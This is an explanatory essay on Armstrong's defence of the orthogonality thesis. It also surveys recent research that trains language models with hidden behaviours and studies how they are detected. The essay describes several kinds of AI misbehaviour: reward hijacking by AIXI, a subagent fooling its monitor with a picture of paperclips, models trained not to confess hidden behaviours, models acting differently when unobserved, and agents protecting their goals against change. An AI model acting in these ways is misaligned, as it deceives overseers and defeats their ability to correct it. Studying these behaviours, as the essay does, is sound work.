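# Stuart Armstrong's 2013 Defence of the Orthogonality Thesis

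## What Armstrong claimed and how it narrows Bostrom's thesis

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a version of the "orthogonality thesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had published a year earlier. The thesis is roughly that high intelligence can go with almost any aim, including aims that people would find monstrous or pointless. Armstrong wanted to counter the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and act on it. If that expectation is right, the makers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need not worry much about what their systems will want, because good values will come with the intelligence. The seventeen-page paper reports no experiments. Armstrong argues first about agents that could exist in theory, then about human-level AIs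 that people could build, and last about machines that outdo people at nearly everything.

### Intelligence and goals

Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations, with limited knowledge and resources. The term has no moral content. He would prefer the word "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because it is well established. He defines an AI as any algorithm, running on some device, that has this ability, including neural networks and evolved programs as well as hand-written code. A human-level AI does any task at least as well as an average person, including composing ironic limericks and finding the best deal on Halloween costumes. A superhuman AI, or superintelligence, exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks.

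An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A chess program built to win has winning as its final goal, and it takes the opponent's queen only because that helps it win.

Armstrong calls the question of whether an agent has a goal very tricky and settles for an informal test of behaviour: an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, then ice cream is among its goals. The test can be applied without looking inside the agent, which suits a paper meant to cover committees and corporations as well as programs. But it is loose enough that a marble that always settles at the bottom of a bowl would seem to pass. A more serious problem for this argument is that the test does not separate final goals from instrumental ones. Armstrong accepts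 that nearly any agent has reason to gather power, so a great many agents would end up powerful from all sorts of starting points, whatever they wanted the power for. He notes in another footnote that an AI that accumulates resources would stop if it found a better way of achieving its goals. A final goal is therefore one that the agent keeps pursuing even when doing so serves no other goal.

### Bostrom's thesis and its caveats

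Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to what Armstrong calls efficiency.

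Bostrom had already hedged the claim in several ways. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these take up memory. An agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision-making, which also takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this does not imply engineers would find it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects human beings.

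### Armstrong's restrictions

Armstrong goes further than Bostrom and says that the thesis, taken literally, is false, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and do not combine freely with it. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true statement, its Gödel statement, that it cannot prove. Suppose an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Each gain in intelligence changes the statement it has to prove, so the goal is mathematically incompatible with such gains. Another agent might want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. It could perhaps start out at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Bostrom mentions a case of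 this kind, a mind that wants to be stupid, as a caveat. Armstrong excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence in this way from the thesis.

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Bostrom's memory caveat concerned agents of low intelligence with complex motives, while this restriction applies to agents of any ability. A commenter on an early draft pointed out that if a goal is a preference ordering over states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any countable means of expression can capture only a vanishingly small share of them. "More or less any" goal therefore has to mean any of the small portion of goals that a mind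 could actually hold. This does little to weaken Armstrong's position in the dispute about morality, since the goals people worry about, such as maximising the number of paperclips in the universe, can be described briefly.

A goal does not have to be achievable, however. An agent can aim to disprove modus ponens, the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B". It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which Armstrong remarks mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

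The thesis covers only final goals. Armstrong grants that agents with very different final goals would probably share instrumental ones: more power, more intelligence, and the ability to cooperate with (or threaten) agents of similar ability. He compares these to what the political philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want. But an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its goals, so one can't infer anything about agents' final goals from the instrumental goals they share.

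Lastly, Armstrong does not claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time, which he thinks would be hard even to define. His thesis concerns which states are possible, that is, whether an agent with a given goal could exist at a given level of intelligence. Since one can always make an agent stupider, only the upper end of the scale needs defending. That remark fits awkwardly with Bostrom's point about memory, but nothing later in the paper depends on it. Because the thesis is restricted to states, it does not rule out a milder opposing view proposed by another commenter on the draft. On this view, an efficient agent with a given goal could exist but would be unstable, so that the smallest drift in its values would carry it towards the "right" goals. Armstrong promised to see whether he could work value drift into the argument, but the published thesis still concerns states.

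Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

"Can exist" could still mean either that such an agent is possible in theory or that people could build one, if they can build an AI at all. Armstrong offers direct evidence for the theoretical claim, beginning with AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable reward-maximiser. He concedes that his results do not "prove" the restricted thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He falls back on what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on what final goals an agent could have, with the same two provisos.

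Armstrong retreats to the weaker thesis because of the kind of argument available to him. Showing that people could build an AI with nearly any goal would require a method of construction that works for nearly the whole range of goals. Armstrong has several separate methods, each of which covers part of that range. Together they may leave gaps, but the weaker thesis can tolerate gaps as long as intelligence itself rules out very few goals. Armstrong maintains that the weaker thesis keeps nearly all the practical implications of the strong one.

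Those implications are modest for the people who build AIs. Armstrong writes that a specific team will build the first AIs, using specific methods and with specific goals in mind, and that its methods will probably target a narrow range of possible goals. The team may succeed, fail, or instil exactly the goals it specified and later realise that it wanted something else. The thesis does not determine which of these will happen. Its relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they need to work carefully to instil the goals they value.

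### From the draft to the published text

Armstrong arrived at that modesty late. On 30 April 2012 Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, tried out one strand of the argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI risk. Wei Dai, a regular commenter there, quoted Bostrom's footnote on possibility and ease and asked whom the thesis was aimed against, given that footnote, and whether any AI researcher believed that arbitrary goals would be impossible even for a builder with unlimited computing power. Armstrong answered a similar question by saying he had philosophers in mind, in particular moral realists (people who hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks) who doubt that AI could become very powerful.

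The full draft, *General purpose intelligence*, followed on the same forum in May 2012. In an opening note, Armstrong wrote that it was aimed mainly at philosophers and would succeed if it forced believers in automatic morality to produce positive arguments instead of treating their view as the default. His claims in the draft were bolder than the ones he later published. He argued that if people could construct human-level AIs at all, they could construct them with "more or less any final goals", and he made the same claim for superintelligent ones. His arguments did not fully support these claims, and he admitted at the end of the section on human-level AIs that his methods might not be enough to get every goal.

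The draft also contained a section called "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", after the approach to probability in which one revises degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Armstrong reasoned that the range of expected goals would shrink as researchers learned how AIs work and what their designers want. Just before the first AIs were built, the thesis would "likely have pretty much collapsed", because the likely outcome would be an AI with particular goals, either those its designers intended or specific errors. Until then, he argued, our ignorance supports a provisional version of the thesis, which is that as far as we know now, superintelligent AIs could have more or less any goals.

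A commenter, almost certainly Wei Dai again, objected that a Bayesian would think in probabilities rather than possibilities, and that Armstrong was clearly wrong if he meant a uniform distribution over the goals AIs will in fact have. (Elsewhere in the thread, Armstrong referred to the exchange with the words "As I said to Wei".) The commenter predicted that a typical AI researcher would grant the thesis and reply that his own approach would probably lead to a benevolent AI. Armstrong explained that he had in mind philosophers who admit they don't know which moral theory is true but are sure that a rational being would find it. From our own position, he thought, that is equivalent to saying that the AI's goals could end up anywhere. He agreed to restructure the section. When the commenter worried that people would cite the paper to AI researchers without the practical arguments that ought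 to follow it, Armstrong promised a disclaimer stressing that this was a partial result.

Armstrong put the accepted text on LessWrong on 18 March 2013, and *General purpose intelligence* (Armstrong 2013) appeared in volume 12 of *Analysis and Metaphysics*. It drops the Bayesian section and adds an admission that the results do not prove the thesis for buildable agents, as well as a section addressed to AI designers. Both additions serve as the promised disclaimer. The remarks about a specific team with specific goals keep the sound part of the Bayesian section without the claim about what we are entitled to expect given our ignorance. "More or less any final goals" became "extremely little constraint", at least for human-level AIs. Nobody in the surviving thread asked for that wording, but it limits the claim to what the draft's arguments had supported.

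Armstrong also added the paragraph on instrumental goals. One commenter had called a strong orthogonality thesis definitely wrong, arguing that avoiding open hostility has enormous instrumental advantages. The new paragraph answers that objection, although Armstrong doesn't connect the two in any of his replies.

### Possible goals and probable goals

Ten years later, Cooper (2022) raised a different form of Wei Dai's complaint in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cooper argued that Armstrong's revised wording shifts between two claims. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but that the phrase "extremely little constraint" more naturally suggests that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any set of motivations. If that were true, friendly AI would be a fluke,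 because few of the possible motivations are compatible with human survival.

There are three claims to keep apart here. P(G) denotes the probability that an AI people actually build has final goal G.

- *Possibility*: for nearly every admissible goal G, a highly intelligent agent with G could exist.
- *Independence*: P(G | high intelligence) = P(G). Learning that the AI is intelligent does not change what one should expect it to want.
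- *Equal likelihood*: P(G | high intelligence) is about the same for every G.

Possibility does not entail independence or equal likelihood. Cars could in principce come in any shape, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the shapes on the road. Independence does not entail equal likelihood either, and Cooper passes over this step rather quickly when describing how people get from "no relationship" to near-certain disaster. If designers choose goals carefully and mostly succeed, P(G) is concentrated on decent goals, and under independence it would stay that way at every level of intelligence.

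Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that anyone who takes "constraint" to mean "almost equally likely" does not know what the word means. This seems right as a point about English, since a constraint rules things out, and the absence of one does not make the remaining options equally probable. Cooper answered that misreadings matter if people act on them, and had run two small polls to see how common they were. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of theoretical possibility. The polls show that some people are confused about the thesis, but the samples were too small, and the answers changed too much with the wording, to give a good estimate of how many.

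Armstrong's text sometimes presents orthogonality as a claim about correlation, though. The published version opens with a list of scientists that the draft lacked, including the left-wing Oppenheimer and the right-wing von Neumann, the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton, and Ted Kaczynski among the outright evil. Armstrong takes these examples as a "hint" that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics, and he glosses "orthogonal" as varying independently, to some extent. Thirteen hand-picked names cannot support a claim about correlation, but they do show that brilliance and bad character can occur together.

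The main arguments are existence proofs and recipes, and they support only the possibility claim. Armstrong reasons that if a single human being ever had some goal, people who can build AIs could build one with that goal, but no step in the argument assigns a probability to anyone doing so. In the section for designers, he contradicts the idea that all goals are equally likely by predicting that training will aim at a narrow part of the space of possible goals. The arguments also don't establish the strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis* on Arbital, an online reference work, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue the goal. Armstrong's weaker thesis could be true even if some goals were far harder to instil than others.

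Armstrong only needs to show that high intelligence and bad goals can go together to achieve the purpose he announced in 2012. Someone who is confident that AI will be good only because they think intelligence must bring morality with it needs that combination to be impossible, or at least needs to explain why it would be rare. The AI researcher whom Wei Dai described is confident because of a particular method of building AIs, and the thesis does not affect that confidence.

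## Whether capable agents with arbitrary goals could exist and be built

Armstrong's argument that capable agents with arbitrary goals could exist in theory starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts with no information about how the world works or what earns reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI treats every computable combination of world and reward function as a hypothesis, and assigns exponentially higher probability to simpler ones.

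### AIXI and the reward signal

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the decision rule as a long nested formula. In simplified form, AIXI compares every plan π, where a plan settles what to do after each possible observation, and follows the one with the largest value of

Σ w(ν) × R(ν, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. R(ν, π) is the expected total reward from plan π if ν is the true environment. The weight w(ν) starts out proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. AIXI then raises or lowers the weight according to how well ν predicted what has happened so far.

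Suppose AIXI has only two hypotheses left, programs of 3 and 5 bits that fit the past equally well. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left would earn 10 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is. Going right would earn 6 in the first case and 30 in the second. The expected value is 8 for left and 10.8 for right, so AIXI goes right.

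Armstrong finds this rule useful because it works the same way whatever the reward is for. Someone could connect the reward to winning at chess, curing malaria or making paperclips, and the agent would pursue it using the same calculation. Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent among reward maximisers, up to a finite constant. This is a little too strong, because AIXI does best on average across environments, weighted by its own starting assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with badly chosen assumptions it may never come to act optimally. But an existence claim needs only a very capable agent for each goal, not the best one.

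Since no physical machine could run AIXI, Armstrong also points to computable relatives, AIXItl and Gödel machines. A commenter on the 2012 draft doubted that these would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. In the published version, Armstrong changed his claim that the thesis "seems trivially true" in the theoretical case to "seems true".

Another commenter found a more serious mistake. The draft treated any goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and claimed that AIXI would work with any utility function. The commenter replied that the claim about AIXI was false. AIXI maximises a signal that arrives through its senses, and without major rewriting it can't have a goal about the world beyond them. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which may model the world as particles or contain nothing that corresponds to an object at all, so a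 designer has no single way to read the number of paperclips from every program. Armstrong thanked the commenter and promised to see what he could rescue.

In the published text, Armstrong claims only that "any measurable goal" can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI is the best of the "reward signal maximisers". He acknowledges in a footnote that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, or how a symbol inside a system comes to refer to something outside it, but he sets that problem aside.

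This concession is larger than it looks because if a paperclip counter supplies AIXI's reward, AIXI pursues high readings and will tamper with the counter if that yields more reward than making paperclips. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to many other utility functions over histories. But a history records the agent's own actions and observations, so these utility functions are still not defined over the paperclips themselves.

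The same work also describes a goal for which no best policy exists. An agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time step t. Acting one step later always gives a slightly larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This doesn't weaken Armstrong's argument, because an agent that acts at step 1,000 gets 0.999 and is capable by any reasonable standard.

His other theoretical agent, which the draft lacked, handles goals about the world better. Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, computes future events and advises an obedient agent inside. Since the supercomputer models the physical world directly, its goal can concern physical objects such as paperclips, provided that someone can define them in physical terms.

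The thesis doesn't require AIXI to suit every goal, since different goals may need different designs. Arbital makes this point with AIXItl as its example of a design with limits. AIXI had seemed to offer a single design for all goals, which would have settled the theoretical question at once.

### The impossible designer

Armstrong next considers agents that could physically exist. He imagines an AIXI-like being with unlimited resources and goal G, whose task is to design an AI that fits in our world and accomplishes G as effectively as possible. The being itself is impossible, but the AI it designs could still be possible, because whether a design would work does not depend on who produced it. Similarly, a chess position has a best move even if no computer could find it. Armstrong concludes that a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist in our world.

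The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the most effective agent for achieving G need not be very intelligent. If G is to keep one valve closed, a bolt may work better than any intelligent agent. This gap matters more if the opponent is right that high intelligence is incompatible with G. The designer would then have to settle for a less intelligent agent with goal G, or an intelligent agent that has a different goal and furthers G while pursuing it. The thought experiment would run as Armstrong describes without producing an intelligent agent whose goal is G.

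One can narrow the gap by considering only open-ended goals, such as maximising the number of paperclips in the universe, where more intelligence nearly always helps. An opponent of the thesis then has to explain what would prevent a designer with unlimited skill from combining such a goal with high intelligence. This is hard to explain, but the argument is best read as a challenge to do so, not as proof that the designer would succeed.

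Armstrong presses the demand by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must accept about some goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so. Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.
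5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce an efficient agent that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says the later claims all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. A commenter on the draft observed that they therefore add nothing. Someone who believes that most goals clash with high intelligence in some hidden way, as wanting to be stupid clashes with it openly, can accept the whole list without assuming anything more. The list can still persuade a reader who has separate reasons to reject one of the later claims, because the first claim is false if any of its consequences is false. Armstrong thinks the fourth is especially implausible and contradicts everything we know about human nature.

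The same commenter thought that human societies were evidence against the thesis, since they would accept very few goals in the long term. This is a fair reply, because although people have pursued many strange projects, it is hard to imagine a society spending centuries counting the sand on Boracay for its own sake.

The published version adds a footnote that helps with the third claim. It describes a truthful and powerful being that offers a society great goods for designing an algorithm with goal G, threatens to destroy the society if it fails, and guarantees that the algorithm will never run. Almost any society would then have a motive to try to design it, however repugnant G might be. The footnote does not support Armstrong's use of the fourth claim, though, because there the society has to achieve G itself, and if it did so under threat, G would be only a means to its survival.

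Another commenter pointed out that someone who denies the thesis needs only one such G. The seven claims are hard to believe of an arbitrarily chosen goal, but the claim that they hold for at least one goal is a "massive disjunction", and so weaker than it appears. The logic is right, but one unreachable goal would not refute a thesis about "more or less any" goal, which already allows exceptions. Armstrong invited the confusion by equating denial of the thesis with the claim that a single G exists. An opponent of the thesis as he worded it would have to show that a large class of goals is unreachable. Showing that intelligence guarantees morality would require that class to include nearly every seriously immoral goal.

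### Goals for human-level AIs

Armstrong then turns to human-level AIs. He assumes that people can build them somehow and asks what range of goals they could give them.

The easiest case is an agent that works out which action has the highest expected utility and takes it. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes such an agent as a planner and a utility function that fit together in any combination, as long as their inputs and outputs match. Builders can then give the agent a new goal by replacing the function. Armstrong adds that the function must be part of the program, not just an outsider's description of the agent's preferences. An economist can summarise a shopper's choices in a utility function, but can't change the shopper's goals by replacing it. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings lack a separate utility function, so Armstrong sets the easy case aside.

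Armstrong's main argument for the harder cases is that AI builders could give an AI any goal a person has had. This follows directly if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain. For other designs he offers looser support: evolution has already produced minds like ours, engineers are likely to imitate the only example of general intelligence they have, and human goals are the easiest for us to understand. His examples of the variety in human goals include saints, serial killers, self-cannibals, conceptual artists and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions.

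Commenters questioned whether these people really differ in their final goals. One pointed out that some serial killers hate their compulsion and some people with strong fetishes would rather not have them. Armstrong answered that he was making an existence argument, so it is enough that some people do embrace such goals. Another commenter raised psychological hedonism, the theory that everyone ultimately seeks pleasure and avoids pain. If it is true, the saint and the torturer share a final goal and differ only in how they reach it, so human final goals vary very little. Armstrong can avoid this only by rejecting the theory or finding a way to turn means into ends.

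Builders could also start from a human goal and change it. They could reward a copy of the saint for increasingly saintly behaviour, or run societies of fast AIs under different evolutionary pressures. They might even edit a goal directly. Armstrong imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but has no wish to meet the people saved, and replaces "saving lives" with maximising the number of paperclips in the universe. Because the worker doesn't want that contact, lives saved are already a distant quantity to increase, and paperclips could replace them without changing much else. Armstrong calls the idea speculative. The worker's concern might be so closely tied to sympathy and to beliefs about suffering that nobody could remove it and leave a working mind.

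Armstrong mentions a few cruder methods. Random changes to an agent's code would give it new goals but probably make it less intelligent. Further evolution could restore its intelligence while undoing only part of the change in goals. An "anti-agent" would have the sole goal of frustrating another agent, even a dead one. Two agents could also merge into a single program that negotiates a joint objective. Armstrong thinks that with all these methods together, people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal a human can comprehend.

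### The gunman and the corporation

Armstrong extends the range of goals an AI could have by pointing out that people do far more things as means than they want for their own sake. They walk dogs, solve equations, bomb villages and put sharks into tanks. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and will do it with their usual intelligence. If builders could make such means an AI's final goals, they could choose from this much larger range.

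The construction puts the gunman and the victim into one program:

1. The builders take a capable subagent that values its own survival above everything else. It need not resemble a human being.
2. They add a simple monitor that measures progress towards G.
3. The monitor punishes or erases the subagent whenever progress is too slow.
4. The subagent works out that advancing G is its only way to survive, and applies all its intelligence to G.

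The combined program then pursues G with the subagent's full ability. In the corporate version, the monitor pays the subagent instead of threatening it. Armstrong notes that some employees have organised the logistics of genocides or designed weapons for money they wanted for other purposes. Inside a program, the "money" could be a reward channel, so the subagent's goal could be anything the "corporation" can measure.

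Whether G is a final goal here depends on whether we mean the subagent, the monitor or the whole system. For the subagent, G is a means to staying alive, and it would drop G as soon as it found another way to do so. The monitor doesn't plan at all. But the whole system brings about G from many starting points and so passes Armstrong's behavioural test, just as a company can seek profit even if none of its staff care about profit for its own sake. It is reasonable to call G the system's goal in this sense, but the system keeps that goal only as long as the monitor can control the subagent, and a human-level subagent may well be cleverer than the simple monitor.

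Armstrong replies that a subagent "anything like a human" would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome come to side with their captors, and the monitor would become unnecessary. G would then be a final goal in the full sense. But he had just said that the subagent need not be close to human, and he gives no reason to expect the same change in an alien mind.

A bad measurement causes a different problem. Suppose the monitor counts paperclips through a camera. The subagent can satisfy it by making paperclips or by holding a picture of paperclips in front of the lens, and the picture takes less effort. The system would then pursue convincing images instead of G. A commenter on the draft had said that the really difficult part of building a paperclip maximiser is keeping the intelligent component from solving its problem by breaking the counter. Armstrong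 wanted the monitor to be simple, but one that a human-level mind can't fool may need considerable intelligence.

So the construction works well for goals that are easy to check and poorly for many goals about the wider world. This weakens Armstrong's claim about how many goals people could deliberately install. But it gives little support to the view that intelligence brings morality, since an AI that uses human-level ability to fool a camera is no more moral than one that makes paperclips.

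### Training a language model towards a chosen objective

Armstrong had no experiments to draw on in 2013. Researchers now train language models towards odd or harmful behaviour so that they can test methods of detecting it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a publicly available model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

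They tested each of the 56 models on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every one showed it more strongly than the original model did. The behaviours were also fairly well hidden. A separate AI investigator identified them in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58% when it also had the most helpful extra tool.

These results support Armstrong's view that builders can direct one capable system toward many different ends, since the same methods worked for aims as different as animal welfare and secret loyalties. But the models were playing a role, because a standing instruction during the tests told them that they were PRISM-4, though it did not tell them what the hidden behaviour was. Flattery is also closer to a habit than to a goal that a model would plan to achieve.

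Armstrong's thesis also requires that an agent can stay capable when its goal is changed. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, follow instructions less well than the originals and have less coherent preferences. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) asked how much of this damage comes from the training method. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. On average, these models kept 85.7% of the original's score for conversation. Wang and colleagues then trained new copies on the same rules with a method that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, and recovered much of the lost ability. Since the rules were the same, they can't explain the part of the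 loss that was recovered.

They also trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make biased medical choices, such as preferring aggressive treatment for young patients. For each bias they used 1,500 examples that should trigger it and 500 that should not. The contrastive method again preserved more medical knowledge than training the model to imitate the biased answers directly. The researchers could reduce the remaining loss of knowledge by averaging the trained model's weights with the original's. One model with the age bias still chose the biased answer about three-quarters of the time when the trained weights made up 80% of the mixture, and the bias became too weak to count only at 60% or less. Armstrong would expect this result if intelligence and disposition are largely separable, although a bias in multiple-choice answers is a very modest disposition.

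Giving a model exactly the intended disposition is harder. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained models on harmful advice in narrow areas such as extreme sports and risky finance. A version of the Qwen 32B model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 18–39% of open questions on other subjects, while fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. The model was fluent and had bad dispositions, but they were much broader than the advice in its training data.

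None of these experiments establishes that a model has a final goal. Some capable systems may not have one. Anthropic has raised the possibility that advanced AI will fail through unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour that serves no consistent objective. To find out whether a model has a final goal, researchers would need to test whether it keeps pursuing its trained objective when doing so brings it nothing else, for instance when it believes that nobody is monitoring or grading it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that this is difficult because a model that takes oversight into account may behave differently under observation, so researchers first have to convince it that the oversight is gone.

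## Superintelligence, oracles and the convergence of goals

Armstrong thinks his thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence. A superintelligent AI has to come from some process, such as directed evolution, repeated self-improvement or design by a committee of lesser AIs. That process might never produce agents with certain goals, even if such agents could exist. Here too he defends only the weaker thesis.

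Armstrong distinguishes two claims that oppose the orthogonality thesis. The convergence thesis is that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. The incompleteness thesis is only that large categories of goals are impossible for them. If nobody could build a superintelligence that pursued cruelty for its own sake, for example, incompleteness might be true, but superintelligences could still have goals as varied as producing paperclips or poetry.

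Both definitions changed after the 2012 draft. In the draft, incompleteness meant that "some goals" were out of reach, so a single unreachable goal would have been enough to satisfy it. A commenter objected that convergence was trivially true, because the AIs people design are bound to be a tiny share of all possible AIs, and asked "Small relative to what?" The published text defines a small set as one smaller than the range of current human motivations.

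Armstrong suspects that convergence owes much of its appeal to its wording. The claim that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. His warning about the word "rational" is fair, but a chess computer can consider only chess, so we can learn little from it about a machine that understands hunger better than we do.

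### Keeping a goal through redesign

The main argument against convergence is that builders want to keep their goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if its successor wants something else, so it has a reason to make the successor want paperclips too. It has the same reason to protect its goal when it modifies itself. Armstrong concludes that convergence requires all of the following to be true for the vast majority of goals G:

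1. A superintelligence with goal G can exist.
2. There can be an entity with goal G that is capable of building a superintelligence.
3. Every attempt by that entity to build a superintelligence with goal G fails, and the result converges on some other goal.
4. This happens even if the entity foresees the change and tries to prevent it.
5. An entity with goal G that raises its own intelligence step by step cannot keep G either.

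The first two are conclusions from earlier in the paper, and the first depends on the thought experiment about an impossible designer. A believer in convergence has to add the other three. Armstrong finds these very unlikely, since an immoral builder would program an AI not to care about morality and would use every available trick to stop the AI's goals from drifting.

The weak point is the inference that a builder that wants to preserve a goal will be able to. The builder is less intelligent than the superintelligence it is trying to make, and may be unable to check its creation's goals. It may also have only one working method, which may not preserve goals. Under Armstrong's April 2012 post, a commenter suggested that a paperclip maximiser could stop improving itself just below the level at which goals converge. Another replied that the maximiser would have to know in advance where that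 level was. A footnote in the published paper offers a different way round the problem, in which a society of closely linked AIs, each below the critical level, could pursue any goal together and still be highly intelligent as a whole.

Armstrong accepts that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which requires only an obstacle that affects certain kinds of goal, whereas convergence requires builders to fail for nearly every goal. A commenter on the draft proposed one such obstacle. A large AI would consist of many parts that can't communicate instantly, and under some value systems the parts might end up fighting each other. Only a few solutions may work, and the commenter thought they would resemble human morality. This is a decent reason to expect that a superintelligence could not have parts that each wanted power for themselves, but it gives little reason to expect kindness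 to outsiders, since armies also have strict rules about how their members treat each other.

Builders may fail for ordinary reasons, such as accidents and bad code, but Armstrong asks why anyone would then expect convergence instead of divergence. A builder who aims for G and misses could produce an AI with any of a much wider range of goals. So even if superintelligent AIs won't have the goals we want them to have, it doesn't follow that their goals will converge. That would require something that makes different failures lead to similar goals.

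### Goals that exist but do not last

The commenter who proposed the milder opposing view, that most goals are possible but unstable, thought this view made much of this part of the paper irrelevant. If the slightest drift carries an agent towards the "right" goals, a harmful superintelligence could arise only from a deliberate attempt to build one, not from bugs or ignorance. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar point by comparing giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its tip, where a puff of wind will sooner or later knock it over.

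Instability alone does not show that an agent cannot keep goal G, because the agent can correct its errors, just as a machine can keep a pencil upright by constantly moving its hand. Suppose that each redesign doubles any difference between the agent's goal and G. A difference of 0.1% exceeds 100% after ten redesigns, since 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.024. But if the agent compares each successor with a stored description of G and removes nine-tenths of the difference, the difference shrinks to a fifth of its previous size with each redesign.

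This also undermines the reassuring part of the commenter's view. Once an agent wants G, it has the same reason to protect G whether its makers chose the goal or instilled it by mistake. A defender of the view would have to show that the agent's goals drift faster than it can correct them, or that they drift before it is able to correct them at all. The defender would also have to explain why the goals would drift toward the right ones, when they could drift in any direction.

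### The oracle argument

Armstrong next argues that if orthogonality is false, nobody can build an oracle. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given action would lead to. If one existed, someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for achieving G. Armstrong counts the pair as a superintelligent AI with goal G.

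Suppose G is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the human-level agent thinks of three plans.

| Plan | Agent's own guess | Oracle's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an existing factory | 5 million | 4 million |
| Found a stationery company | 8 million | 2 million |
| Design a faster machine | 3 million | 9 million |

Without help, the agent founds the company and gets 2 million paperclips. With the oracle, it designs the machine and gets 9 million. But suppose a fourth plan, using an undiscovered chemical process, would produce 900 million. The agent can't think of this plan, so it never asks the oracle about it. The pair has superhuman foresight but only human-level imagination, so it falls short of Armstrong's definition of a superintelligence, which requires beating the best human at almost everything.

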